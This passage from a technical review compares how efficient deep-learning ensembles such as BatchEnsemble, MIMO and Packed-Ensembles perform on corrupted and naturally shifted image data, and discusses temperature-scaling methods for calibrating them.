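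A second version of the single run saved seven members with 90% of the weights removed, instead of three with 80% removed. On clean CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 82.2% to 82.6% and lowered NLL from 0.672 to 0.653. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.7% and NLL rose from 2.156 to 2.410. Each of the seven members also trained for less time, so sparsity may not be the only cause. Choosing the number of members on clean validation images would have led to the ensemble that did worse on corrupted ones.

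Sparse networks are hard to run quickly because the remaining weights are scattered through each layer. *NeuroTrails* tested its three-member model on an ordinary processor, using software designed for sparse networks:

| CIFAR-100 (*NeuroTrails*) | Images per second | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single dense model | 55.8 | 79.8 |
| Dense ensemble, 3 members | 18.7 | 83.5 |
| Sparse TreeNet, 80% removed | 26.5 | 83.8 |
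| Sparse TreeNet, 95% removed | 52.1 | 83.1 |
| Sparse TreeNet, 99% removed | 68.6 | 80.2 |

With 80% of the weights removed, the sparse model needs 47% of the single model's operations, yet it ran at about half the single model's speed. With 95% removed, it ran almost as fast as the single model but lost 0.8 points of accuracy. With 99% removed, it was faster than the single model but had lost almost all of the ensemble's gain.

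### How much width the base network can spare

All these methods make members more independent by giving each one less capacity, so they work best when the base network has more capacity than its task needs. On ImageNet, for example, Laurent and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 3 with an ordinary ResNet-50 to give the members more capacity, which made the packed ensemble 2.3 times the size of the single model. It still reached only 77.9% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the single model and 79.2% for the deep ensemble, and on ImageNet-R it also kept only part of the deep ensemble's gain. With a ResNet-50 four times as wide, a packed ensemble with $\alpha=2$ reached 81.3%, between the single model's 80.2% and the deep ensemble's 82.1%. It therefore kept 58% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain, up from 7% with the ordinary ResNet-50.

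More recent results on other tasks are less favourable than those on CIFAR. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) describe a software library that includes Packed-Ensembles and Masksembles, and use it to compare the methods. In one test, they used a U-Net to label every pixel in images of synthetic driving scenes. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The single model scored 71.6%, the packed ensemble 71.9%, the deep ensemble 74.9% and Masksembles 67.6%. The packed ensemble used $\alpha=2$ with four members. Lafage and colleagues suspect that its members had too few parameters and suggest $\alpha=3$, which would make the ensemble about 2.25 times the size of the single model.

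A packed ensemble can also do worse than the single network it replaces. Lafage and colleagues tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. The packed version reached 79.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.78, compared with 80.7% and 0.71 for the single model. A deep ensemble of three models reached 82.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.65.

Small networks for tabular data follow the same pattern. In the 2022 study, Laurent and colleagues predicted Boston house prices by splitting a network of 200 hidden units into three members of about 133 units each ($\alpha=2$). The root mean squared error was 2.218, compared with 2.219 for a deep ensemble. Lafage and colleagues split a network of 50 hidden units into five members. With $\alpha=3$, each member had 30 units and the error was 2.230. With $\alpha=4$, each had 40 units and the error fell to 2.154, still above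 the deep ensemble's 2.040. Both packed versions also had a worse NLL than a single network.

Training one network at the width of a single member is a useful check before building a packed ensemble. It takes less compute than a full training run, and a large drop in accuracy compared with the full-size network suggests that the members will be too weak. The comparison should include shifted data if available, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments seven thin members did better than three larger ones until the images were corrupted.

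## Side-by-side results on corrupted and shifted images

Most of the results so far come from experiments with different networks and baselines, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank the methods. Havasi and colleagues came closest to a common test by comparing MIMO with several other efficient ensembles and a deep ensemble in one software framework, using a 28-layer wide ResNet for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

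### Corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet

| Accuracy, % / NLL / ECE (Havasi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.1 / 1.050 / 0.153 | 51.4 / 2.700 / 0.239 | 40.5 / 3.200 / 0.105 |
| Naive multi-head | 76.6 / 0.969 / 0.144 | 52.1 / 2.339 / 0.156 | 40.6 / 3.250 / 0.122 |
| TreeNet | 75.5 / 0.969 / 0.137 | 53.5 / 2.295 / 0.176 | 42.4 / 3.052 / 0.073 |
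| MIMO | 76.6 / 0.927 / 0.112 | 53.7 / 2.284 / 0.129 | 43.3 / 3.030 / 0.106 |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.5 / 1.020 / 0.129 | 54.1 / 2.490 / 0.191 | 41.8 / 3.180 / 0.110 |
| Four half-width networks | 77.2 / 0.840 / 0.089 | 53.7 / 2.190 / 0.111 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9 / 0.810 / 0.087 | 54.1 / 2.270 / 0.138 | 42.1 / 2.990 / 0.051 |

The half-width networks are separate networks with half the usual number of filters. Each has about a quarter of the usual weights, so four are about as large as one ordinary network. Members of a packed ensemble with $\alpha=2$, $M=4$ and $\gamma=1$ have the same width, so this row is a rough stand-in for Packed-Ensembles, which did not yet exist when these results were produced.

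The next table converts these scores into shares of the deep ensemble's gain.

| Share of gain kept, %: accuracy / NLL / ECE | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive multi-head | 28 / 34 / 14 | 26 / 84 / 82 | 7 / −24 / −31 |
| TreeNet | −33 / 34 / 24 | 78 / 94 / 62 | 120 / 70 / 59 |
| MIMO | 28 / 51 / 62 | 85 / 97 / 109 | 175 / 81 / −2 |
| BatchEnsemble | 78 / 13 / 36 | 100 / 49 / 48 | 81 / 10 / −9 |
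| Four half-width networks | 61 / 88 / 97 | 85 / 119 / 127 | – |

Among the efficient methods, BatchEnsemble has the highest accuracy on both corrupted CIFAR sets but the worst NLL. On ImageNet-C, MIMO and the TreeNet are more accurate than both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble has the second-worst NLL. The NLL ranking changes less between datasets than the accuracy ranking. The half-width networks have the best NLL wherever Havasi and colleagues tested them, followed by MIMO and then the TreeNet, which ties with the naive multi-head model on CIFAR-10-C.

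The accuracy shares are rough because the deep ensemble gained only 1.6 to 2.7 points and the published scores have no error bars. On CIFAR-10-C, a change of 0.3 points in a method's accuracy would move its share by 17 percentage points.

The high NLL shares on CIFAR-100-C call for caution for a different reason. The single model was badly calibrated there, and even the naive multi-head model, whose heads were nearly identical, kept 84% of the gain. BatchEnsemble's 49% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The half-width networks were slightly less accurate than full-size ones, so their 119% doesn't prove that they distinguish the classes better.

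BatchEnsemble raised accuracy but did little to improve NLL, which could be the effect of a better single network. Havasi and colleagues also trained a single ResNet-50 with twice as many filters. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 45.0%, well above the deep ensemble's, but its ECE rose to 0.150 and its NLL was 3.100. BatchEnsemble's changes on ImageNet-C are in the same directions but much smaller. MIMO also gained accuracy there without improving its ECE, perhaps because its two members often received the same image in training.

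Longer training probably raised the weight-sharing methods' shares of the gain. They trained for longer than the single model and the deep ensemble's members. On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble trained for 135 epochs and the TreeNet for 150, compared with 90 for the single model and each deep ensemble member, and MIMO also repeated the examples in each batch. However, MIMO and the TreeNet had only three members on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, while the deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble had four. With more members, the TreeNet might have kept more of the gain, but MIMO might not have had the capacity for them.

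MIMO and the half-width networks were the fastest at prediction after the wide ResNet. On one core of a Google TPU, an accelerator for neural networks, the wide ResNet took 0.632 milliseconds per CIFAR image, MIMO 0.639, the half-width networks 0.823, the TreeNet 0.961, the deep ensemble 2.536 and BatchEnsemble 2.552. On that hardware, BatchEnsemble saved only storage at prediction time compared with the deep ensemble, and the half-width networks saved a similar amount with much better NLL.

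Havasi and colleagues also report results for dropout, which did much worse than the single model on corrupted CIFAR images. But they used only one forward pass per prediction, so there were no outputs to average, and their figures do not measure how dropout performs as an ensemble.

### Artistic renditions: ImageNet-R

Laurent and colleagues compared a different set of methods on ImageNet-R, with four members in each ensemble. The larger network is a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width and about 15 times as many parameters.

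| Accuracy, % / NLL on ImageNet-R (Laurent and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | NLL share kept | Larger ResNet-50 | NLL share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 23.5 / 5.187 | – | 26.0 / 5.190 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 21.0 / 6.148 | −312% | 23.4 / 6.079 | −222% |
| Masksembles | 21.2 / 5.139 | 16% | – | – |
| MIMO | 23.4 / 5.115 | 23% | 25.8 / 5.278 | −22% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 23.8 / 4.978 | 68% | 26.6 / 4.848 | 85% |
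| Deep ensemble | 24.9 / 4.879 | 100% | 28.2 / 4.789 | 100% |

Packed-Ensembles came closest to the deep ensemble with both networks, but mainly in NLL. They kept just 21% of its accuracy gain with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 27% with the larger one. The ordinary ResNet-50 results also required a packed network 2.3 times the size of the single model. With the larger ResNet-50, the packed ensemble kept 85% of the NLL gain with only 2% more parameters than the single model, which is better evidence that a wide network can hold several useful members with few extra parameters.

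All these probabilities are poor in absolute terms. A classifier that ignored the image and gave each of the 200 ImageNet-R classes equal probability would have an NLL of 5.30. The single models barely beat that, and BatchEnsemble does worse.

BatchEnsemble probably did badly because of unstable training on ImageNet and the limits of shared weights. Even on clean ImageNet images, its accuracy was 1.9 points below the single model's with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.5 points below with the larger one. But Havasi and colleagues trained a BatchEnsemble of the ordinary ResNet-50 that was slightly more accurate than the single model on both clean and corrupted images.

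The table omits Masksembles for the larger network because its published figures appear to contain a copying error. Masksembles and BatchEnsemble have identical accuracy and NLL on ImageNet-R, and identical results on three scores for detecting unfamiliar images, although their accuracy on clean images differs by 2.1 points.

The MIMO results are also doubtful as a test of the method. Laurent and colleagues label these runs $\rho=1$ without defining $\rho$. Havasi and colleagues use $\rho$ for the repetition probability, and by that definition a value of 1 would reduce MIMO to a naive multi-head model.

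Two details fit that reading. MIMO's scores stay close to the single model's on clean and shifted ImageNet data. In their ImageNet tests of how well models detect unfamiliar images, Laurent and colleagues also used disagreement between members for the other ensembles but plain confidence for MIMO and the single model. They may still have meant something else by $\rho$. But even if they trained the members fully independently, they put four into a ResNet-50, which Havasi and colleagues found too small for two. The low MIMO scores are therefore weak evidence against a well-configured version.

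Laurent and colleagues report that Packed-Ensembles had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE of the methods they plotted on CIFAR-100-C. This agrees with the strong results of the half-width networks on the same images. The deep ensemble stays ahead on ImageNet, which leaves a network less spare capacity.

### Natural shifts

There is much less evidence on naturally occurring shifts. Havasi and colleagues tested MIMO on several further datasets, but without a deep ensemble for comparison, so their results don't show what share of a deep ensemble's gain MIMO kept. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

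| ResNet-50 (Havasi and colleagues) | Single model | MIMO, 2 members |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: accuracy, % / NLL / ECE | 76.2 / 0.939 / 0.032 | 77.5 / 0.887 / 0.037 |
| ImageNetV2: accuracy, % / NLL / ECE | 64.4 / 1.58 / 0.074 | 65.7 / 1.51 / 0.084 |
| ImageNet-A: accuracy, % / NLL / ECE | 0.7 / 8.09 / 0.425 | 1.4 / 7.76 / 0.432 |
| ObjectNet: score, % | 25.9 | 28.1 |

MIMO beat the single model in accuracy and NLL on every dataset, and did better on two video stability tests. Its accuracy lead on ImageNetV2 was 1.3 points, the same as on the original test set, so it was no more resistant to the shift than the single model. Its ECE was slightly worse in all three rows that include it.

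*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study that compares deep ensembles with approximate Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets. Two of those methods, SWAG and Rank-1 variational inference (the Bayesian version of BatchEnsemble), are low-compute ensembles or close relatives of one.

They also tested both methods on CIFAR-10-C, using a 20-layer ResNet and averaging 50 sampled networks per prediction. The CIFAR-10-C results allow a synthetic shift to be compared with natural ones.

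| Share of NLL gain kept, % (Seligmann and colleagues) | Clean CIFAR-10 | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 66 | 55 | 38 | 33 |
| SWAG | 38 | 61 | 78 | 102 |
| Rank-1 variational inference | −55 | 16 | 52 | 87 |

As the corruption grew, dropout kept less of the deep ensemble's gain over the single model, while the other two methods kept more. At severity 5, SWAG, which needs only one training run, had an NLL of 0.927, compared with 0.937 for the deep ensemble and 1.494 for the single model. However, it kept only 16% of the accuracy gain, with 69.6% accuracy against the deep ensemble's 73.3%.

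Confidence explains much of the difference. Seligmann and colleagues report a signed calibration error, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On clean images, SWAG's confidence was 4.2 points too low on average and the single model's was 4.5 points too high. Heavy corruption pushes every model toward overconfidence, so SWAG, which started out underconfident, was almost perfectly calibrated at severity 5. The Rank-1 model followed the same pattern, although it was less accurate than the single model at every severity. The deep ensemble might have kept its lead if its logits had been scaled to make it equally underconfident on clean images.

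The advantage did not carry over to natural shifts. The following table covers three image classification tasks. iWildCam involves identifying 182 animal species in photographs, with test images from new camera locations. FMoW involves classifying land use in satellite images, with test images from years outside the training period. RxRx1 involves identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, with test images from new experimental batches. For these tasks, Seligmann and colleagues applied Rank-1 inference only to the last layer.

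| Accuracy, % / ECE / NLL on shifted data (Seligmann and colleagues) | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 70.8 / 0.140 / 1.514 | 51.8 / 0.353 / 3.503 | 8.3 / 0.262 / 7.197 |
| SWAG | 73.3 / 0.117 / 1.317 | 52.0 / 0.327 / 3.150 | 8.6 / 0.301 / 7.549 |
| Rank-1, last layer | 75.0 / 0.078 / 1.198 | 51.2 / 0.328 / 2.995 | 4.3 / 0.078 / 7.577 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 75.2 / 0.019 / 1.068 | 56.9 / 0.128 / 2.141 | 12.2 / 0.071 / 5.677 |

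SWAG kept 44% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain over the single model on iWildCam and 26% on FMoW, but did worse than the single model on RxRx1 (−23%). The Rank-1 model kept 71% of the gain on iWildCam and 37% on FMoW, and also did worse than the single model on RxRx1 (−25%). Dropout was close to the single model on iWildCam and FMoW and worse on RxRx1.

The WILDS results are not exactly comparable with those on CIFAR-10-C because the WILDS experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet and averaged only ten samples per prediction. All five members of each deep ensemble also started from the same pretrained network, with only their last layers initialised differently. The deep ensembles still improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points on each task.

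Even within one row, a model can do well on one metric and poorly on another. On RxRx1, the Rank-1 model achieved 96% of the deep ensemble's improvement in ECE but classified only about half as many images correctly as the single model. Its ECE was good because its confidence was low along with its accuracy. On iWildCam, it nearly matched the deep ensemble's accuracy, but its macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, was 0.265, compared with 0.280 for the single model and 0.312 for the deep ensemble. Its extra correct answers must have come mostly from common species, so it would not have improved a survey of rare animals. The size of its gap to the single model is uncertain, since the single model's F1 score has an interval of ±0.020.

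Rank-1 inference did better when Seligmann and colleagues applied it to the whole network and trained from scratch. In PovertyMap, a model estimates the wealth of an area from satellite images, and the test set contains countries absent from training. The researchers fixed the standard deviation of each member's prediction at 0.1, far below the typical error of about 0.5, so only disagreement between members could widen the averaged prediction. The calibration error, here the gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals, was 0.382 for the single model, 0.283 for the deep ensemble and 0.212 for Rank-1 inference. SWAG scored 0.386, which suggests that its members barely differed. The Rank-1 result is encouraging for BatchEnsemble's design, but the Rank-1 model also sampled random variation around each of its five members and took 3.9 times as long to train as a single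 model.

On the two WILDS text tasks, which used a fine-tuned pretrained transformer, the deep ensemble gained almost nothing over a single model. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group of online comments was 41.9%, compared with 42.0% for the single model. Measuring other methods by their share of the deep ensemble's gain is therefore not meaningful here. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members started so close together that they converged to the same solution.

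Batch normalisation caused much of the drop in performance on a seventh dataset, Camelyon17, which therefore received less attention. The stored averages came from the training hospitals and did not suit tissue slides from another hospital. Computing the averages from each test batch closed the performance gap between familiar and shifted data without any ensemble. Batch normalisation can also cause differences between efficient ensembles, since some methods give each member its own normalisation layers and others share them across members.

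This study did not test BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Masksembles, Packed-Ensembles or snapshot ensembles, and neither did the 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues, whose eight tasks include iWildCam and a version of Camelyon17. Anyone who uses one of these methods on data from a new hospital or camera is extrapolating from results on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions.

### What holds across the studies

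The most consistent finding is that BatchEnsemble has weak NLL on shifted images. Zamyatin and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, found in 2026 that it kept 22% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain over a single model at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C. Havasi and colleagues' scores give 13% on the same benchmark and 10% on ImageNet-C. The two teams disagree about accuracy, where BatchEnsemble fell below the single model in one study and kept 78% of the gain in the other. The dispute over whether BatchEnsemble works is therefore partly about which metric matters. The NLL finding applies to convolutional image classifiers, whereas Blørstad and colleagues found BatchEnsemble comparable to deep ensembles on tables and time series.

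Separate members keep most of the NLL gain if the base network is wide enough. Half-width networks and Packed-Ensembles kept between 68% and 119% of it across four combinations of network and dataset. The accuracy gain depends much more on the task. They kept 61% and 85% of it on corrupted CIFAR but only 21% and 27% on ImageNet-R.

MIMO's results depend on the configuration. It kept 51% to 97% of the NLL gain in its inventors' tests, but between −22% and 23% in the runs labelled $\rho=1$. Inventors usually know best how to tune their own method, and in both large comparisons the inventors' method had the best NLL of the efficient ensembles that share or divide one network. The half-width networks are therefore especially informative, because Havasi and colleagues included them only as a baseline and they still beat MIMO on NLL on both corrupted CIFAR sets.

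Results on clean images do not reliably predict results on corrupted or shifted ones. The next table compares the share of the NLL gain that each method kept on clean and corrupted images in Havasi and colleagues' experiments.

| Share of NLL gain kept, %: clean / corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive multi-head | −4 / 34 | 20 / 84 | 21 / −24 |
| TreeNet | 2 / 34 | 47 / 94 | 138 / 70 |
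| MIMO | 80 / 51 | 89 / 97 | 85 / 81 |
| BatchEnsemble | 36 / 13 | 65 / 49 | −2 / 10 |
| Four half-width networks | 98 / 88 | 87 / 119 | – |

TreeNet appears to offer no benefit on clean CIFAR-10 and to outperform a deep ensemble on clean ImageNet, but under corruption it achieves 34% and 70% of the deep ensemble's gain, respectively. Under corruption, MIMO's share falls by 29 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and rises by 8 on CIFAR-100. A clean test can still rule out a method that has trained badly, as BatchEnsemble did in Laurent and colleagues' ImageNet runs. Choosing among the remaining methods requires shifted data that resemble the expected use. Even on those data, raw NLL reflects both how well a method separates the classes and how cautious its predictions are.

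## Calibrating a cheap ensemble when the data will shift

An ensemble's confidence depends partly on its members and partly on the averaging of their predictions. Temperature scaling can adjust this confidence, but it becomes less reliable as the data shift away from those used to fit the temperature. The result also depends on whether the scaling comes before or after the averaging.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

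An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average of its members' confidences:

$$\max_y \bar p(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta_m).$$

The members' average confidence equals the ensemble's confidence only when all the members share a top class. If one of two members gives two classes probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the other gives (0.3, 0.7), their confidences average 0.75. The averaged prediction is (0.55, 0.45), so the ensemble's confidence is 0.55.

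Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the size of the effect for two classes. Let $p$ be the probability given to one class, and let $y$ be 1 if that class is right and 0 if not. Their score is

$$\text{DC}(p)=\mathbb E\bigl[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr].$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the squared error one would expect if $p$ were the true probability. The score is therefore positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. With equal weights, their result for an ensemble becomes

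$$\text{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{DC}(p_m)-2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2\Bigr].$$

Averaging lowers the score by twice the spread of the members' predictions. If two members predict 0.9 and 0.5 for an input, the spread is 0.04, so averaging lowers the score on that input by 0.08. This brings the ensemble closer to calibration if the members are overconfident, but makes it underconfident if they are already calibrated and their predictions differ at all.

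Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated for the class they predict, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. This is because a calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence, and averaging the members' predictions can't raise confidence above the members' average. Suppose the members are 80% accurate with an average confidence of 0.80, and the ensemble is 84% accurate. The ensemble's average confidence is at most 0.80, so it is underconfident by at least four points. To be calibrated, an ensemble that improves accuracy therefore needs somewhat overconfident members or a correction after averaging.

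The same mechanism helps explain why deep ensembles hold up under shift. Their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging lowers confidence most where it is most likely to be too high, whereas a temperature divides the logits by the same number for every input. An efficient ensemble whose members barely differ, like the usual version of BatchEnsemble in the CIFAR-10-C test by Zamyatin and colleagues, benefits little from this averaging.

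### Mixup and label smoothing

Some training methods make an ensemble's members underconfident before any averaging. Mixup, for example, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. This often helps a single model, which tends to be overconfident, but Rahaman and Thiery found that it can hurt an ensemble, including low-compute kinds. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging raised ECE from 3.34% to 5.49% for SWAG and from 4.92% to 9.05% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, it raised both by about one percentage point.

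*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020), which shares its lead author with the BatchEnsemble paper, reached the same conclusion. The experiments used 28-layer wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five seeds. Mixup made BatchEnsemble, dropout and deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their ECE. With mixup, BatchEnsemble was more underconfident than a single model. Label smoothing also harmed calibration on CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 20% or more of the label's probability to other classes.

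Mixup and label smoothing together probably explain why Laurent and colleagues got such a poorly calibrated deep ensemble of wide ResNets on CIFAR-100.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, CAMixup, compares accuracy with confidence for each class on validation data after every epoch, then applies mixup only to the classes on which the model is overconfident. When a BatchEnsemble was trained on CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied mixup to cats and dogs in over 80% of epochs, and to cars and ships in under 10%. It cut BatchEnsemble's ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where BatchEnsemble's ECE was 1.5% with CAMixup and 2.0% and 2.1% for the two versions without it.

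Mixup's effect on ensembles is less clear under shift. It made them more accurate on corrupted images, and because models tended to become overconfident as the corruption grew, some initial underconfidence could be useful. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) instead trains each member with a different augmentation and mixes in some unaltered images. This approach improved accuracy and calibration on both ordinary and out-of-distribution data.

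### When clean ECE ranks methods backwards

The ImageNet results of Laurent and colleagues show that calibration on clean images can be misleading. The table gives ECE on clean ImageNet and on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. It leaves out Masksembles for the larger network because of the apparent copying error in those figures.

| ECE, clean / ImageNet-R (Laurent and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Larger ResNet-50 |
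|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.121 / 0.082 | 0.022 / 0.172 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.035 / 0.165 | 0.024 / 0.203 |
| MIMO | 0.147 / 0.059 | 0.015 / 0.189 |
| Masksembles | 0.209 / 0.011 | – |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.180 / 0.022 | 0.103 / 0.075 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.053 / 0.105 |

With the ordinary ResNet-50, the ECE ranking on ImageNet-R is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on clean images. The deep ensemble moves from worst to second best, and BatchEnsemble moves from best to worst. With the larger network, the packed and deep ensembles have the two worst ECEs on clean images and the two best on ImageNet-R.

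ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but comparing it with accuracy can help. The deep ensemble of ordinary ResNet-50s had an accuracy of 79.2% and an ECE of 0.233 on clean images. Overconfidence alone can't explain that ECE, because the ensemble's average confidence would have to be 1.025, above the maximum of 1. If the whole calibration error was underconfidence, which is more plausible, its average confidence was about 0.56.

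On ImageNet-R, the ensemble's accuracy was 24.9%, and its ECE of 0.018 means that its average confidence was between 23% and 27%. Accuracy fell by 54 points but confidence by only about 31, and the ensemble's initial underconfidence offset the difference. The good calibration was partly luck, since the same ensemble would probably have remained underconfident on a milder shift.

Choosing an ensemble by ECE alone is risky, whether ECE is measured on clean or shifted data. BatchEnsemble had the lowest ECE on clean data but the worst accuracy and NLL on ImageNet-R. Masksembles had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-R, but it was less accurate there than the single model. It is better to compare NLL on shifted data and to report average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE, since the sign of that gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

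These scores are for unscaled probabilities. A temperature fitted on clean images would have been below 1 for an underconfident deep ensemble, and it would have raised the ensemble's confidence on ImageNet-R too. Correcting the calibration error on clean images could therefore have made calibration worse under shift.

### Three ways to fit a temperature

*Individual scaling* fits one temperature $T_m$ to each member's own validation NLL and then averages:

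$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\bigl(z_m(x)/T_m\bigr)_y.$$

*Joint scaling* uses the same formula with one shared $T$, chosen to minimise the NLL of the averaged prediction. Both methods can change which class the ensemble predicts.

*Scaling after averaging*, which Rahaman and Thiery call "pool-then-calibrate", applies one temperature to the ensemble's probabilities:

$$p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{\bar p(y\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{k}\bar p(k\mid x)^{1/T}}.$$

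Applying a temperature $T$ to the ensemble's averaged probabilities leaves the predicted class unchanged. For example, $T=0.5$ squares the probabilities before normalising them, so (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.845, 0.155). On small training sets, Rahaman and Thiery found that scaling after averaging could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble.

In 2025, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared these methods on four tasks, using deep ensembles of four or eight members. The table shows results with 2% of the training data held out as a common validation set.

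| ECE / NLL (Fredsgaard and Schmidt) | No scaling | Individual | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.009 / 0.130 | 0.012 / 0.132 | 0.006 / 0.129 |
| Molecular graphs | 0.033 / 0.440 | 0.053 / 0.449 | 0.049 / 0.456 |
| Forest cover (tabular) | 0.003 / 0.085 | 0.002 / 0.085 | 0.002 / 0.085 |
| News articles | 0.020 / 0.234 | 0.038 / 0.239 | 0.021 / 0.234 |

Individual scaling made the ensemble's ECE worse on three of the four tasks. On CIFAR-10, it improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's ECE, as the theory predicts. Joint scaling matched or beat individual scaling on ECE, but it was clearly better than no scaling only on CIFAR-10. In a smaller test with one seed, joint scaling and scaling after averaging gave nearly identical NLL and ECE.

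The size of the validation set mattered as much as the method. On CIFAR-10, joint scaling with 50 or 100 validation images raised the average NLL to 0.544 and 1.052, because some runs produced very poor temperatures. With 250 images, joint scaling was stable and gave an ECE of 0.006. But holding out 20% of the data raised the unscaled ensemble's error from 4.1% to 4.7%, because the members had less to train on. On the molecular graphs, even about 660 validation examples were too few for joint scaling to help.

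Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that scaling brought no significant further benefit when they stopped training based on the whole ensemble's validation NLL. All of these tests used data from the training distribution, so they don't show which method is best under shift.

### What changes under natural shift

Roschewitz and colleagues reached a different recommendation in their 2025 study, which tested natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks:

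| Task | Classes | Change in the shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (animals) | 17 | New subtypes, such as polar bears instead of black bears |
| Entity30 (natural images) | 30 | New subtypes |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 182 | New camera locations |
| DomainNet (objects) | 345 | Drawings, paintings and clip art instead of photographs |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Other scanners |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Other scanners and patients |
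| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 2 | Different staining |

When temperatures were fitted to data from the training distribution, scaling each member of a three-model ensemble before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling after averaging. On unshifted data, scaling after averaging was better for five of the eight tasks.

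The two studies are compatible if slight underconfidence protects an ensemble when the data shift. Scaling each member individually calibrates the members, but averaging them then leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar data. This underconfidence is a fault while the data stay the same, but it offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes. Scaling after averaging removes it.

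Individual scaling may have done well for a second reason. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their members from a pool of different architectures, and an overconfident member can dominate an average. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* for pairs of a standard model and one trained for robustness. They calibrated both models on familiar data before averaging. Over 11 natural shifts, the pair's accuracy averaged 74.5%, compared with 65.2% for the standard model and 72.3% for the robust one. The members of a BatchEnsemble or packed ensemble share an architecture and a training procedure, so separate temperatures would probably help them less.

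Roschewitz and colleagues also tested adding images from outside the training distribution to the calibration set. They used photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, and labeled each with equal probability for every class. The number of added images was about 10% of the original set. This improved single models' calibration under shift but sometimes worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both, including on the shifted retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides, probably because the unrelated images lower the members' confidence and averaging lowers it again.

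Training can create a similar margin without temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues trained ensemble members with label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which both reward predictions that spread probability over more classes. Without scaling, these ensembles were much better calibrated under shift than ordinary ensembles on every task, but often had a worse ECE on familiar data.

### A procedure for cheap ensembles

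The comparisons of temperature methods above all used ensembles of full networks. For cheap ensembles, there is direct evidence that mixup can cause underconfidence in BatchEnsemble, SWAG and dropout, but there is none on when to apply temperature scaling under shift. The choice of temperature method in step 4 is therefore an extrapolation for BatchEnsemble, MIMO, snapshot and packed ensembles.

1. Hold out one validation set that no member trains on, usually 1–5% of the training data and at least several hundred examples. A common set also avoids leakage through BatchEnsemble's shared weights. If possible, collect a separate labelled set that resembles the expected shift.
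2. On the validation set, compute accuracy, NLL and average confidence minus accuracy, for the ensemble and for each member. If the members are already underconfident, retrain with less mixup or label smoothing, or try CAMixup.
3. Measure the entropy difference between members. If it is close to zero, averaging hardly changes confidence and the three temperature methods will give nearly the same result, so use one joint temperature.
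4. If the members do differ, fit both individual temperatures and a joint one, and keep the unscaled ensemble as a third candidate. Leave unrelated images out of the calibration set.
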